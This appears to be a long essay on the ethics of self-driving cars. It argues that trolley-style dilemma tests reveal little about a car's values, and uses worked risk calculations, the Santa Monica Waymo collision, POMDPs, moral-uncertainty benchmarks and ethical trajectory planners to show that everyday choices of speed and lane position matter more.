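Lamport applies the argument to a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road. Suppose a row of cars start at slightly different distances to the left or right and all keep their speed. When they draw level with the tree, their positions form an unbroken line from the left verge to the right, and the line runs through the trunk. Some of the cars crash although both sides were clear. If the drivers may slow down, each car can slow more the closer it would come to the trunk, so the line bends back and passes in front of the tree. A car in the middle stops, and its driver may take a while to decide which way to go, but nobody gets hurt.

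When somebody is inside a car's stopping distance, the car can no longer avoid them by stopping. It may then hit someone because it did not choose a side in time, a third outcome that no dilemma test offers as an answer.

The problem also arises in flight. An aeroplane can pass a balloon on any side, including above and below, and any of these paths can bend into any other. The paths therefore all belong to one homotopy class, and the aeroplane has no discrete choice to make. Lamport proves that if the aeroplane must keep going, some starting positions still lead to a collision. The same would apply to a drone that cannot hover.

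In practice a computer can pick a side in good time, because a planner works with digitised measurements and can compare two costs in a fixed number of steps. Indecision can still occur in the circuits that digitise the continuous signal, but Lamport explains that the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed. When the costs of left and right are nearly equal, however, a millimetre of sensor error can reverse the choice, and the next measurement can reverse it again. A car that keeps switching drives down the middle, so engineers often add a penalty for abandoning the previous plan. A neural network that turns camera images directly into a steering angle is more prone to driving down the middle, because it is normally a continuous function. If it steers left for one image and right for another, it must steer straight ahead at some point in any gradual change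 from the first image to the second.

A car's choice of side near the tipping point is therefore poor evidence of its values. It may have gone left because of a preference, a sensor error or the plan it made a twentieth of a second earlier.

### What unrealistic cases are for

One-shot dilemmas may be relevant even if a controller never faces one. Philosophers have used imaginary cases for centuries without expecting to meet them. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) grants for the sake of argument that cars will never encounter a trolley case, but replies that this would make such cases irrelevant only if a case had to occur to be relevant. An analogy with physics suggests that it doesn't have to. No real gas is ideal, yet the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, describes fairly well how the pressure, volume and temperature of many real gases are related.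 Similarly, an idealised case can show which properties of an act make it right or wrong.

In an example from Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist kills several pedestrians, or accelerate into him and save them. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Most people would presumably say that it may brake, so something besides the amount of harm must count, such as the difference between killing and letting die. The argument works even if this exact situation never occurs.

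Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, thinks that critics have misunderstood the purpose of trolley cases, which is to isolate one variable, as a laboratory experiment does, rather than to model real driving. Philosophers take two similar cases that prompt different judgments and ask what explains the difference. Suppose five people have run into a car's path, following a friend who crossed its lane safely, while a seventh person waits on the pavement. Few would want the car to mount the pavement and kill the person waiting, although many would divert a trolley from five people to one. Lawlor explains the difference by arguing that pavements should remain safe spaces even when more people die as a result. He concludes that cars should not swerve if doing so endangers others, which is close to Davnall's rule but rests on moral grounds.

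The method needs reliable judgments about cases, and Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, doubts that we have them. Most people think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five. Yet the psychologist Joshua Greene found that a majority would accept pulling a switch to drop the same man through a trapdoor. No moral principle obviously justifies the difference. Königs concludes that irrelevant details influence such judgments, and probably judgments about car crashes too. He wants ethicists to reason from general principles instead, and doubts that the Moral Machine's results carry much moral weight.

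If Königs is right, the problem affects measurement as well as moral theory. A test can still measure a preference that is morally confused. But when the answer changes depending on whether the dilemma involves a push or a trapdoor, the answer to one version does not predict the answer to the other, let alone driving behaviour.

### From a principle to a measurement

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, object, as Fried did, that a trolley case has one person choosing between known outcomes. If a truck veers into a self-driving car's lane, the truck's exact weight, how slippery the road is and whether the truck driver will steer back are all uncertain. They add that many people plan a car's responses in advance and may consider anything relevant, whereas a trolley case permits only a few facts. Trolley cases also set aside moral and legal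 responsibility, which nobody can ignore after a real crash.

Lawlor answers that the method depends on differences, and his own argument for safe spaces uses the differences in responsibility that Nyholm and Smids complain about. This succeeds as a defence of trolley cases in moral theory, but it does not help anyone infer from an agent's answer how the agent will drive. Lawlor says that he is defending the method of moral philosophers, who use a case to start an argument, and not the surveys of psychologists. The philosopher Travis LaCroix has objected to a similar shift in purpose when dilemmas are used as AI benchmarks.

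The dispute about risk shows what the shift costs. Keeling replies to Nyholm and Smids with the standard theory of decisions under risk. A car should choose the action a with the highest expected utility,

Σ cr(ωᵢ) u(xᵢ),

where each ωᵢ is a way the world might be, cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of belief in it, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what a would bring about there. Trolley cases help to settle what belongs in u, and the same things belong in it whether or not the outcomes are certain.

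Even on Keeling's terms, we can know what belongs in u without knowing how much it counts. Suppose five passengers will certainly die unless their car swerves towards a pedestrian. Score each passenger's death at −1 and killing the pedestrian at −k. If a controller refuses to swerve when the pedestrian is sure to die, its k is greater than 5. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people would still accept a 1% chance of killing him, so for them 0.01k is less than 5 and k is below 500. Lawlor would refuse even at 1%, a risk he considers far from negligible, so his k is above 500, although he would rather call it a constraint than a weight. Lawlor and the people Nyholm and Smids have in mind would give the same answer in a dilemma test, but cars built to their views would drive quite differently.

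Engineers trust the gas law, which Keeling uses as a comparison, because experiments have shown how far real gases depart from it, and under what conditions. Anyone who infers a car's values from its answers to dilemmas needs similar evidence of how well those answers predict its driving. Keeling does not claim to have this evidence. He accepts that trolley cases fail as direct inputs to the software that handles crashes, but recommends using them to work out what matters before engineers design it.

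*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Basl and Behrends, 2020) shows how a correct principle can produce an answer that looks wrong. It describes two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One would fill half the training data with unavoidable crashes, so that the car learns to steer towards the smaller group. The other would leave out such crashes and use only data on ordinary driving, so that the car gets into fewer of them. If, over some great distance, the first approach leads to 110 deaths in ordinary driving and 3 in unavoidable crashes, and the second leads to 100 and 5, then the second saves eight lives and the principle recommends it. Yet the second programmer's car may steer into five people to spare one, and anybody who tested it with that dilemma would wrongly conclude that its designer did not care how many people died.

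## Choices made before the emergency

In Basl and Behrends' example, two programmers disagree about training data, and most of the deaths happen in ordinary driving. A dilemma test can't measure how a car behaves in ordinary driving, because it treats the speed the car chose a few seconds earlier as a fixed part of the scenario.

### Passing a parked van

Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van when a pedestrian steps out from behind it, 12 metres ahead. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At an approach speed of v metres a second, it covers 0.5v metres before the brakes act and has 12 − 0.5v metres left. It reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

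√(v² − 14 (12 − 0.5v)),

and if the number under the root is negative, it stops in time. From 30 km/h (8.3 metres a second), the car stops 2.9 metres short. From 40 km/h it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h, and from 50 at about 40. The highest approach speed from which it can still stop is about 36 km/h.

All three cars do the same thing once the pedestrian appears, so a test that starts at that moment would show no difference between them. If a second person is standing where the car could swerve, the two faster cars face something like the dilemma of the man and the boy, while the slowest only has to brake.

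The choice that separates them comes early. A car that slows gently from 50 to 30 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 31 metres and 2.8 seconds. At twenty commands a second, its controller issues about 55 small braking commands, all while the road ahead looks empty. Skipping any one of them would make almost no difference.

### What a speed implies about a life

Slowing down costs time. The last 100 metres before the van take 12 seconds at 30 km/h and 7.2 seconds at 50, a difference of 4.8 seconds. To weigh those seconds against the danger, we need the chance that a pedestrian dies at a given impact speed. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019), a meta-analysis of crash studies, estimates that each extra kilometre an hour multiplies the odds of death by 1.11. The risk reaches 5% at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 and 50% at 59. A curve that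 comes close to these figures is

P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.104 (u − 59))),

where u is the impact speed in km/h. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias and of a trend over time in the results, so the numbers below are rough.

| Approach speed | Time for 100 m | Impact speed | Chance of death if somebody steps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12.0 s | none | 0 |
| 40 km/h | 9.0 s | 21 km/h | 1.8% |
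| 50 km/h | 7.2 s | 40 km/h | 12% |

Let q be the chance that somebody steps out 12 metres ahead on a given pass. Let W be the number of seconds of delay that the controller treats as equal to one death. The cost of an approach speed, in seconds, is then

travel time + W × q × P(death).

Driving at 40 instead of 30 saves 3 seconds and adds 0.018q to the chance of a death, so it is worthwhile only if W is below about 167/q. Going from 40 to 50 saves another 1.8 seconds but adds about 0.10q, so it is worthwhile only if W is below about 18/q. A controller that picks 40 from these three speeds therefore has a W between 18/q and 167/q. If q is one in a million, W is between seven months and five years of delay per death.

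For comparison, someone who valued each second of a pedestrian's remaining 40 years the same as a second of a passenger's time would set W at about 1.26 billion. A car with that W would slow to 30 whenever q was above one in 7.5 million.

This calculation leaves out injuries, anyone who steps out nearer or farther away, how a planner divides risk between several people, and how small risks add up over a long drive. But it includes a quantity that the usual dilemma test can't measure, because neither option in that test takes extra time.

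An observer can't infer W from speed alone either. A car that passes the van at 50 may give little weight to a pedestrian's life, or its software may have estimated that almost certainly nobody is there. The choice depends only on W multiplied by q, so the observer also needs to know what q the car used.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign when the girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 miles an hour. The speed limit there was 25, but a 15-mile-an-hour zone ended only about 40 feet before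 the point of impact. The girl reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the impact speed as under 6 miles an hour. It adds that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14. Like a dilemma test, this comparison starts at the emergency. It gives both drivers the same speed and position and covers only what they do after the child appears.

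The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school "exercised appropriate caution" before the collision, given that it was drop-off time and there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the approach speed could matter. The Waymo car slowed from 17 to 6 miles an hour, which reduced the square of its speed by 289 − 36 = 253. A car travelling at 15 has to lose only 225 to stop. By this rough calculation, if the Waymo car had been travelling at 15 and had braked as hard from the same spot, it would have stopped just short of the girl, assuming she was still in its way. That doesn't prove 17 was too fast, since the limit was 25 and a careful human might have driven at 17 too. But Waymo's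 comparison can't show whether 17 was too fast, because it holds the approach speed fixed.

### What the car can't see

Engineers describe a problem like the van's as a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the state s and takes an action a. The next state is s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), whatever happened earlier. Roff gives chess as an example, since both players can see the whole board. In a POMDP the agent gets only an observation o, such as a camera image, which has probability O(o | s′, a) if the true state is s′. It therefore keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it at each step:

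b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts how the situation may have changed since the last step. The factor O then raises the probability of states that would explain what the camera recorded.

Suppose the car is approaching at 50 km/h and its belief puts the chance of a child behind the van at 1%. The camera then detects what look like feet under the chassis, which it would do 60% of the time if a child were there and 1% of the time if nobody were. The probability of a child rises to 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0099), or about 38%. In a POMDP, a policy maps beliefs to actions, and the value function gives the expected total reward from a belief. The value therefore drops when the feet appear, before anybody has stepped into the road.

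An action can also be worth taking for the information it provides. If the car moves half a metre away from the van, it can see further around the van, and if it slows down, it has longer to look. No action in a dilemma test has this kind of value, because the agent has all the information at the start.

Roff argues that the morally important choices lie in the "value functions" of such systems, and that trolley problems distract from them. A learning system would have to rehearse trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would first have to decide which answers were right, because the mathematics can't supply them. The objectives of everyday driving also conflict with one another, and an engineer has to choose how to rank them or trade them off. Roff considers it absurd to hold a car to a moral obligation not to kill, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its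 objectives.

Strictly speaking, engineers choose the reward function, and the value function follows from it. Roff uses "value function" for both what the software maximises and what society cares about, and acknowledges the double meaning. Roff also notes that POMDPs often can't be solved exactly, so engineers simplify. How a car passes the van may therefore reflect those simplifications as well as anybody's priorities.

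The objection about right answers applies to ordinary driving too. Mathematics can't determine W, and people may disagree about it as much as they do about the man and the boy. But a car has to act on some trade-off between time and risk whenever it passes a van, while it may never have to choose between two victims. This difference supports Roff's order of priorities, but not the stronger claim that trolley problems are a fallacy.

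### When nobody writes down a reward

In 2018 Roff expected carmakers to make greater use of POMDPs. Many developers now instead train a neural network end to end to turn camera images more or less directly into a path. The POMDP still describes the problem such a car faces, since it can't see through a van either. But it describes the software less well, because the network may have learned to slow down near vans without computing any explicit probability that a child is behind one. If the network learned by copying recorded drives, as the motion part of Alpamayo did, there is also no written reward to examine.

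A car that copies human drivers' speed but reacts faster or slower than they do makes a different trade-off between time and risk. Suppose the drivers in the recordings pass vans at 40 km/h and take one second to react. If somebody steps out 12 metres ahead, the drivers hit that person at 38 km/h, with about a 10% chance of death. A car that travels at the same speed but reacts in half a second hits the person at 21 km/h, with about a 2% chance of death. It saves as much time as the drivers do but takes only about a fifth of the risk. If it reacted more slowly than the drivers, it would take more risk than they do.

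Roff's description fits Hu and colleagues' planner better, because the researchers set its weights by hand. Developers who refine an imitation-learned policy with reinforcement learning also have to specify a reward. When a system only imitates, its developers make the decisions Roff wants to examine mostly by choosing the recordings, as Basl and Behrends' programmers do, and by setting the tests that a new version must pass before release.

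### Crossings and left turns

Himmelreich would rather discuss everyday situations, such as a crossing with poor visibility, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a busy junction. Human drivers handle these by feel. An engineer has to specify what "slow down" means, and the answer depends on whether another car is close behind and how many people are likely to be about at that hour. Copying human drivers avoids the need to write the rule, but it also copies their habits. Studies that Himmelreich cites have found that drivers' willingness to yield varies with pedestrians' age and race, and with income.

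If a fleet of 3,000 cars ran the same software, each car passed 100 parked vans a day, and q were one in a million, the fleet would kill about 13 people a year at 50 km/h, about two at 40, and none at 30. Compared with driving at 30, the fleet would save about 17 years of travel time a year at 50 and about ten at 40. The value of q is invented, but the example shows how a setting that no passenger would notice can matter across a fleet.

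Himmelreich's most troubling example concerns liability. In American law, damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants lose, so a manufacturer has an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. In the van example, W would be higher on some streets than on others. A dilemma test that described two pedestrians by age and sex would not detect this difference. Adding their incomes would not help if the software responded only to the neighbourhood.

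Himmelreich considers such trade-offs political as well as moral, because people who disagree about them still have to share the roads. Speed also affects emissions, noise and traffic flow, and somebody has to decide whether passengers may pay for a faster setting.

### Trolleys on a grid

Some researchers have tried to make dilemmas sequential. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) uses four small grid worlds in which a trolley moves one square at every time step. The agent can walk to a switch and divert the trolley. In some versions it can also push a large man onto the track, sometimes after lying to a guard, or set off a "doomsday" that harms a great many people.

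The agent is uncertain which moral theory is right. It assigns each theory a credence, or degree of belief, and learns a separate Q for each. In these worlds utilitarianism counts everybody harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes. Since the theories may have no common scale, Ecoffet and Lehman let them vote. In one system, each theory has a budget of votes to spend over the episode. In the other, called variance voting, theory i's vote for action a is

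Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the credence, μᵢ(s) the theory's average Q over the available actions, and σᵢ the typical spread of its Q values around that average. Dividing by the spread stops a theory from winning just because it uses bigger numbers. In principle it also helps with short time steps, because the differences in Q and their spread shrink together.

In one of the worlds, the trolley will hit ten people unless the agent diverts it towards two or pushes the large man. Under utilitarianism, pushing scores −1, diverting −2 and doing nothing −10. Under deontology, the scores are −4, −1 and 0. If the two theories have equal credence and the case is treated as a single decision, variance voting gives diverting 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27. The agent chooses the compromise, which is to divert. Under the budget system, the agent takes the option ranked highest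 by the theory with the higher credence, and practically never diverts.

Variance voting has its own weakness, which is that an agent's choice can depend on an option it would never choose. Suppose an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism can only divert the trolley from ten people to one or do nothing. It will divert the trolley. But if we add the doomsday option, which both theories rank last, most of utilitarianism's voting strength goes into opposing doomsday, and the agent does nothing. A car's controls always allow many terrible options that a dilemma test leaves out.

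*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of 98 environments, made from 11 layouts with different numbers of humans, animals and robots as potential victims. A simulated robot has to reach a goal while one or more trolleys run along fixed tracks. The robot can move, wait, pull levers and push others. The benchmark measures moral performance separately from success at this task, using a weighted average of scores from 0 to 1 on a ranked list of norms. The weights increase so steeply with rank that, at the default precision, a change of 0.01 in one norm's score outweighs all lower-ranked norms combined.

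In one layout, doing nothing kills five people, pulling a lever kills three and pushing a bystander kills one. With two norms, the formula gives the higher one a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1, and produces these scores:

| Action | Deaths | "Don't kill by pushing" ranks first | "Minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
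| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The ranking is almost absolute here because the agent either pushes or doesn't. On a street, where the risks are small, the ranking would become an exchange rate of 200 to 1. If an action raises the chance of breaking the higher norm by one in ten million, an improvement of more than one in 50,000 in the lower norm's score outweighs it.

Rosen and colleagues trained agents with several reinforcement learning methods. In the classic switch case, with a utilitarian ranking, an agent that learned only from the task reward scored 0.037, while one acting at random scored 0.297. A method that maximises reward under a limit on moral cost scored 0.890, but another of that type scored 0.024. An agent whose reward included a penalty for breaking the norms did best in all 14 combinations of layout and ranking, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996. That penalty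 came from the same ranked list as the final score, so the result shows mainly that an agent can learn norms that are spelled out for it. Scores also need to be compared with a baseline, since random actions earned 0.955 in one self-sacrifice layout.

Ecoffet and Lehman point out that an agent's small actions shape the moral situations it will meet later. In their own worlds, the agent can hardly do this, because the trolley is already out of control when the episode begins and the agent can't slow it or warn anybody. One experiment has two trolleys in a row, and under the budget system the theories saved votes for the second. But the world resets in between, so the first decision doesn't affect how dangerous the second one is.

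Early moves matter a little more in MoralityGym, because a robot that heads for its goal first may not reach the lever in time. But they can't keep the trolley from running away. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Roff cites, observed that most people would never face a trolley case if trolleys were safer, bystanders couldn't reach the switches and signs kept people off the tracks. Neither set of environments lets the agent take precautions like these.

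A better test would let the agent drive the trolley, with a working brake, a timetable to keep and a blind bend before the fork. The experimenter could then record how fast the agent takes the bend, how often it reaches the fork unable to stop, and whom it hits. Two agents that always steer towards the smaller group might differ tenfold in how often they have to choose between the groups at all.

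### Asking about the approach

A defender of dilemma tests could reply that the question can start earlier, by asking whether the car should pass the van at 30, 40 or 50. In theory this is right. Game theorists routinely replace a sequence of moves with a single choice among complete plans, each of which specifies what to do in every situation that might arise. A question that listed such plans, with all their possible outcomes and probabilities, would leave nothing out.

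Nearly everybody would answer yes to "Should the car slow down for the van?", and that answer wouldn't distinguish between slowing to 45 km/h and slowing to 30. A useful question has to include the chance that somebody steps out and how far ahead, the harm that would follow at each approach speed, and the time lost at each speed. It also has to specify what the car will be able to see on the way and how it may respond, since "pass at 50 unless feet appear under the van" is a different policy from "pass at 50". Because the software will repeat its choice at every similar van, the question should also include how often that will be.

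A questioner can vary q and see when the answer changes. An agent that chooses 50 when q is one in 100 million, and 40 when q is one in ten million, has a W between about 6 and 53 years of delay per death. That range is far more informative than knowing whom the agent would hit. The question supplies q, but on the street the car has to estimate it. If the car puts the chance that a child will run out between stopped cars near a school at a tenth of its true value, it will drive as if the child's life were worth a tenth as much.

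## How a motion planner divides risk between people

When a car passes a parked van, its speed affects how much risk it creates, and its position in the road affects who bears that risk. Giving a cyclist on one side more room usually means giving somebody on the other side less. Motion planners make this choice, mostly unnoticed, throughout an ordinary drive.

### Risk without a trolley

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) argues that engineers should treat the ethics of driving as risk management. Risk here means an event's severity multiplied by its likelihood. A car's position in its lane, the room it leaves a pedestrian and its distance from the vehicle ahead all carry some risk of a crash. When software repeats the same choices on every trip, any imbalance in how they divide that risk between people shows up in actual crashes.

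Goodall begins with a child who runs into the road at the mouth of a tunnel. In the usual dilemma, the car can only hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. A real car could also swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, and it would miss the child if the child moved just far enough the other way.

A patent that Google obtained in 2015 illustrates the alternative with a self-driving car stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light. The car could see the light from the left lane, but another vehicle might hit it there. The method calculates a penalty for each bad event by multiplying its magnitude by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. Losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. The penalties total 8, or 58 if the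 car plans to turn right at the light, and the car should move only if seeing the light is worth more than the total. The numbers are only examples, but anyone can see from them how the car would weigh one risk against another.

Goodall also quotes the US Department of Transportation's 2015 recommended values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time. At those values, one death equals about 2.5 billion seconds of delay. A controller with that W would slow to 30 km/h for the parked van whenever the chance of someone stepping out exceeded about one in 15 million.

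These calculations don't determine what is fair, as Goodall shows with another patent. A car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise total harm, it should stay further from the truck than from the small car, since Goodall assumes that hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would then have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and nobody would have consulted either group. Goodall thinks this may be legal but seems unfair.

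Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, call such cases "statistical trolleys". On any one trip, a shift of a few centimetres almost never matters. If the same situation occurs millions of times, some crashes are practically certain, and the shift influences who is in them. The bull bar of the title is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle but makes it more dangerous to pedestrians. A driver who fits one moves risk from one group of people to another without choosing a victim.

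### Twenty-four centimetres

Suppose a car passes between a cyclist on its right and another vehicle on its left. Let D be the distance between them, not counting the car's own width, and let x be the gap between the car and the cyclist. The chance of hitting either one falls exponentially with distance, at a rate set by a length s. If s is 0.3 metres, every extra 30 centimetres cuts the chance to 37% of what it was. A collision with the cyclist has a harm weight of h₁, and one with the other vehicle's driver has a weight of h₂. The expected harm of one pass is

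E(x) = p₀ [h₁ e^(−x/s) + h₂ e^(−(D−x)/s)],

where p₀ sets the overall level of danger. Moving away from the cyclist shrinks the first term and increases the second. E is lowest where the two terms are equal, and taking logarithms there gives

x = D/2 + (s/2) ln(h₁/h₂).

With equal weights, the car drives down the middle. A weight ratio of 5 to 1 moves it 24 centimetres away from the cyclist, and a ratio of 1.1 to 1 moves it 1.4 centimetres. Google's patent also has a 5 to 1 ratio between hitting a pedestrian and being hit by an oncoming vehicle.

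Neither shift looks like a moral decision on a single pass. But suppose a fleet makes a billion such passes, and on each one a car in the middle has a one in 100 million chance of hitting the cyclist and the same chance of hitting the driver.

| Weight of cyclist to driver | Shift from the middle | Cyclists hit | Drivers hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | none | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 1.4 cm | 9.5 | 10.5 |
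| 5 to 1 | 24 cm | 4.5 | 22.4 |

The fleet with the 5 to 1 weighting has 34% more collisions than the one that keeps to the middle, although its weighted harm is 25% lower.

If the car must hit either the cyclist or the driver, and the outcome of each choice is certain, both weighted controllers will hit the driver. As with the man and the boy, this shows only which weight is larger, but the car's path depends on their ratio. A test can recover the ratio by using probabilities. If the choice is between certainly hitting the driver and possibly hitting the cyclist, the 5 to 1 controller will risk hitting the cyclist when the probability is below 20%, and the 1.1 to 1 controller will do so when it is below 91%.

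Even that works only if the controller gives a death the same weight at every probability, and Goodall suggests that the weight should instead rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Governments use the value of a statistical life, $9.4 million in his example, to decide which safety improvements to pay for. But nobody thinks that paying this amount gives someone the right to kill, or consults the figure before rescuing trapped miners. If a controller worked as Goodall suggests, a dilemma with certain deaths would measure the weight at its highest, while nearly all driving involves risks close to zero.

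An observer can't infer the weights from the car's position alone. A 24-centimetre shift implies a ratio of 5 to 1 if s is 0.3 metres, 2.2 to 1 if s is 0.6 metres, and 25 to 1 if s is 0.15 metres. The car would also drive in the same place if the planner weighted both people equally but estimated that the cyclist was five times as likely to swerve into its path. Many planners assume that errors in predicting people's positions follow a bell curve, in which case the shift also depends on the room available. With a standard deviation of half a metre, the 5 to 1 weighting moves the car 15 centimetres when D is 3 metres and 11 centimetres when D is 4 metres.

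But an observer can average the car's position over many passes. If the position varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, about 200 passes are enough to detect even the 1.4-centimetre shift, and a fleet could collect that many in an afternoon.

### A planner with five ethical principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that explicitly calculates how to divide risk between people. The planner repeats four steps at every time step.

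1. It generates many candidate trajectories from the car's current state and estimates the risk that each one imposes on each road user.
2. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk falls to a lower level, and the planner may use it only if nothing better exists.
3. It computes a cost for every trajectory in the highest level available.
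4. It carries out the cheapest one for a single time step and starts again.

The risk in the first step is a collision probability p multiplied by a harm H. For the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user will go, with a bell-shaped spread around the likeliest path. The harm estimate starts from how abruptly the collision would change a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

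Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The root is the speed at which they approach each other. If a 1,500-kilogram car runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 5 metres a second, the cyclist's velocity changes by 4.7 metres a second and the car's by 0.3. A curve fitted to American crash records converts Δv and the area of impact into a number between 0 and 1, based on the chance of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, and deliberately left out age and sex.

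A trajectory creates a different risk at each moment, and the planner uses the highest one for each person, which is one of several possible risk metrics. It then combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

J_B is the average risk over all road users, so it favours the lowest total. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it favours equality. J_M is the greatest harm anybody might suffer, however improbable, raised to a power the designer chooses. J_R is a discount for responsibility. For instance, if somebody has broken a traffic rule, the planner gives that person's risk less weight, but never zero weight. The fifth principle is the limit on acceptable risk.

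If we ignore the car's own occupants, the first two principles agree in the lane example. The position with the lowest expected harm is also the one where the cyclist and the driver bear equal expected harm, although the driver is then five times as likely to be in a collision. The worst-case term doesn't affect the position, because a collision with the cyclist would be equally harmful wherever the car drove in the gap, and only slowing down would reduce that harm.

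In other situations the principles conflict. Suppose one trajectory gives two people risks of 1 and 5 in a million, and another gives both of them 5. The first is better for one person and worse for nobody. But if J_B (the average) and J_E (the inequality) have equal weights and everything else is the same, the first totals 3 + 4 = 7 and the second 5 + 0 = 5, so the planner chooses the second. With two people, it can choose to raise the safer person's risk whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. Geisslinger and colleagues also want the planner never to seek a higher risk for somebody who broke a rule. This requires J_R, the discount for responsibility, to be an average like J_B, but their formula gives it as a plain sum. With two road users and a discount of 0.6 for one of them, the printed formula would reward the planner for endangering that person.

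In ordinary driving, the planner minimises J_risk plus terms for comfort and progress towards the destination. When no valid trajectory remains, because a collision is unavoidable or every option exceeds the limit on acceptable risk, it minimises J_risk alone. A dilemma test would therefore put the planner into this emergency mode. Two versions could give the same answer to every dilemma while one overtook cyclists far more readily, because its designers had set a higher risk limit or given more weight to progress.

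Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit and the weights for society to decide. With a limit of zero, the car couldn't move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In their experiments, they weighted all the principles equally.

Simulations of 2,000 scenarios compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical and selfish planners both did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car, because a collision hurts them more.

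The researchers judged the ethical planner by the same calculated risks it was minimising, so its lower figures partly reflect the choice of measure. Total harm to people outside the car in the simulated accidents, a more independent check, was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between calculated risk and simulated harm to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulated road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the team switched off the responsibility principle.

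### Whose estimate of the risk

In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), an agent learns to divide risk by trial and error. It chooses a sideways position, a speed and a time in which to reach them, and ordinary controllers turn these into steering and braking. The agent maximises a reward for driving well, J(π), while keeping its accumulated ethical risk, D(π), below a threshold η. The ethical risk follows Geisslinger and colleagues' formulation. During training, the agent works on

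J(π) − λ (D(π) − η),

where λ is the price of risk in units of reward. The price rises while the agent exceeds the threshold and falls when it has risk to spare. Li and Okhrin report less ethical risk than with their baseline methods and no loss of driving performance, in simulations based on recorded traffic. To predict pedestrians and cyclists, however, they used the paths those people really took, with some noise added, which a car on the road couldn't know.

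The designer of such an agent sets the threshold η, and training determines λ, the weight on risk. The same η will generally produce a higher λ in busy traffic, where risk is hard to avoid, than on empty roads. The agent's trade-off between risk and progress therefore depends on the recordings as well as on the designer's judgement, and the designer may never have considered that trade-off as a number.

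Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that earlier planners, including Geisslinger and colleagues', estimate everyone's risk from the car's point of view. If a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know what the car is about to do. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore compute two risks for each pair of road users. One is based on the car's uncertainty about the other person and the harm to the car, and the other on that person's presumed uncertainty about the car and the harm to that person.

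The study compared three planners: an "egoistic" one that minimises only the risk to its own car, an "altruistic" one that minimises only the risk to other road users, and a "collective" one that minimises the average of the two. When turning left at a T-junction, the egoistic planner went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited. When merging, the collective planner took a narrow gap if other drivers could easily predict its path, and otherwise slowed down and took a wider one.

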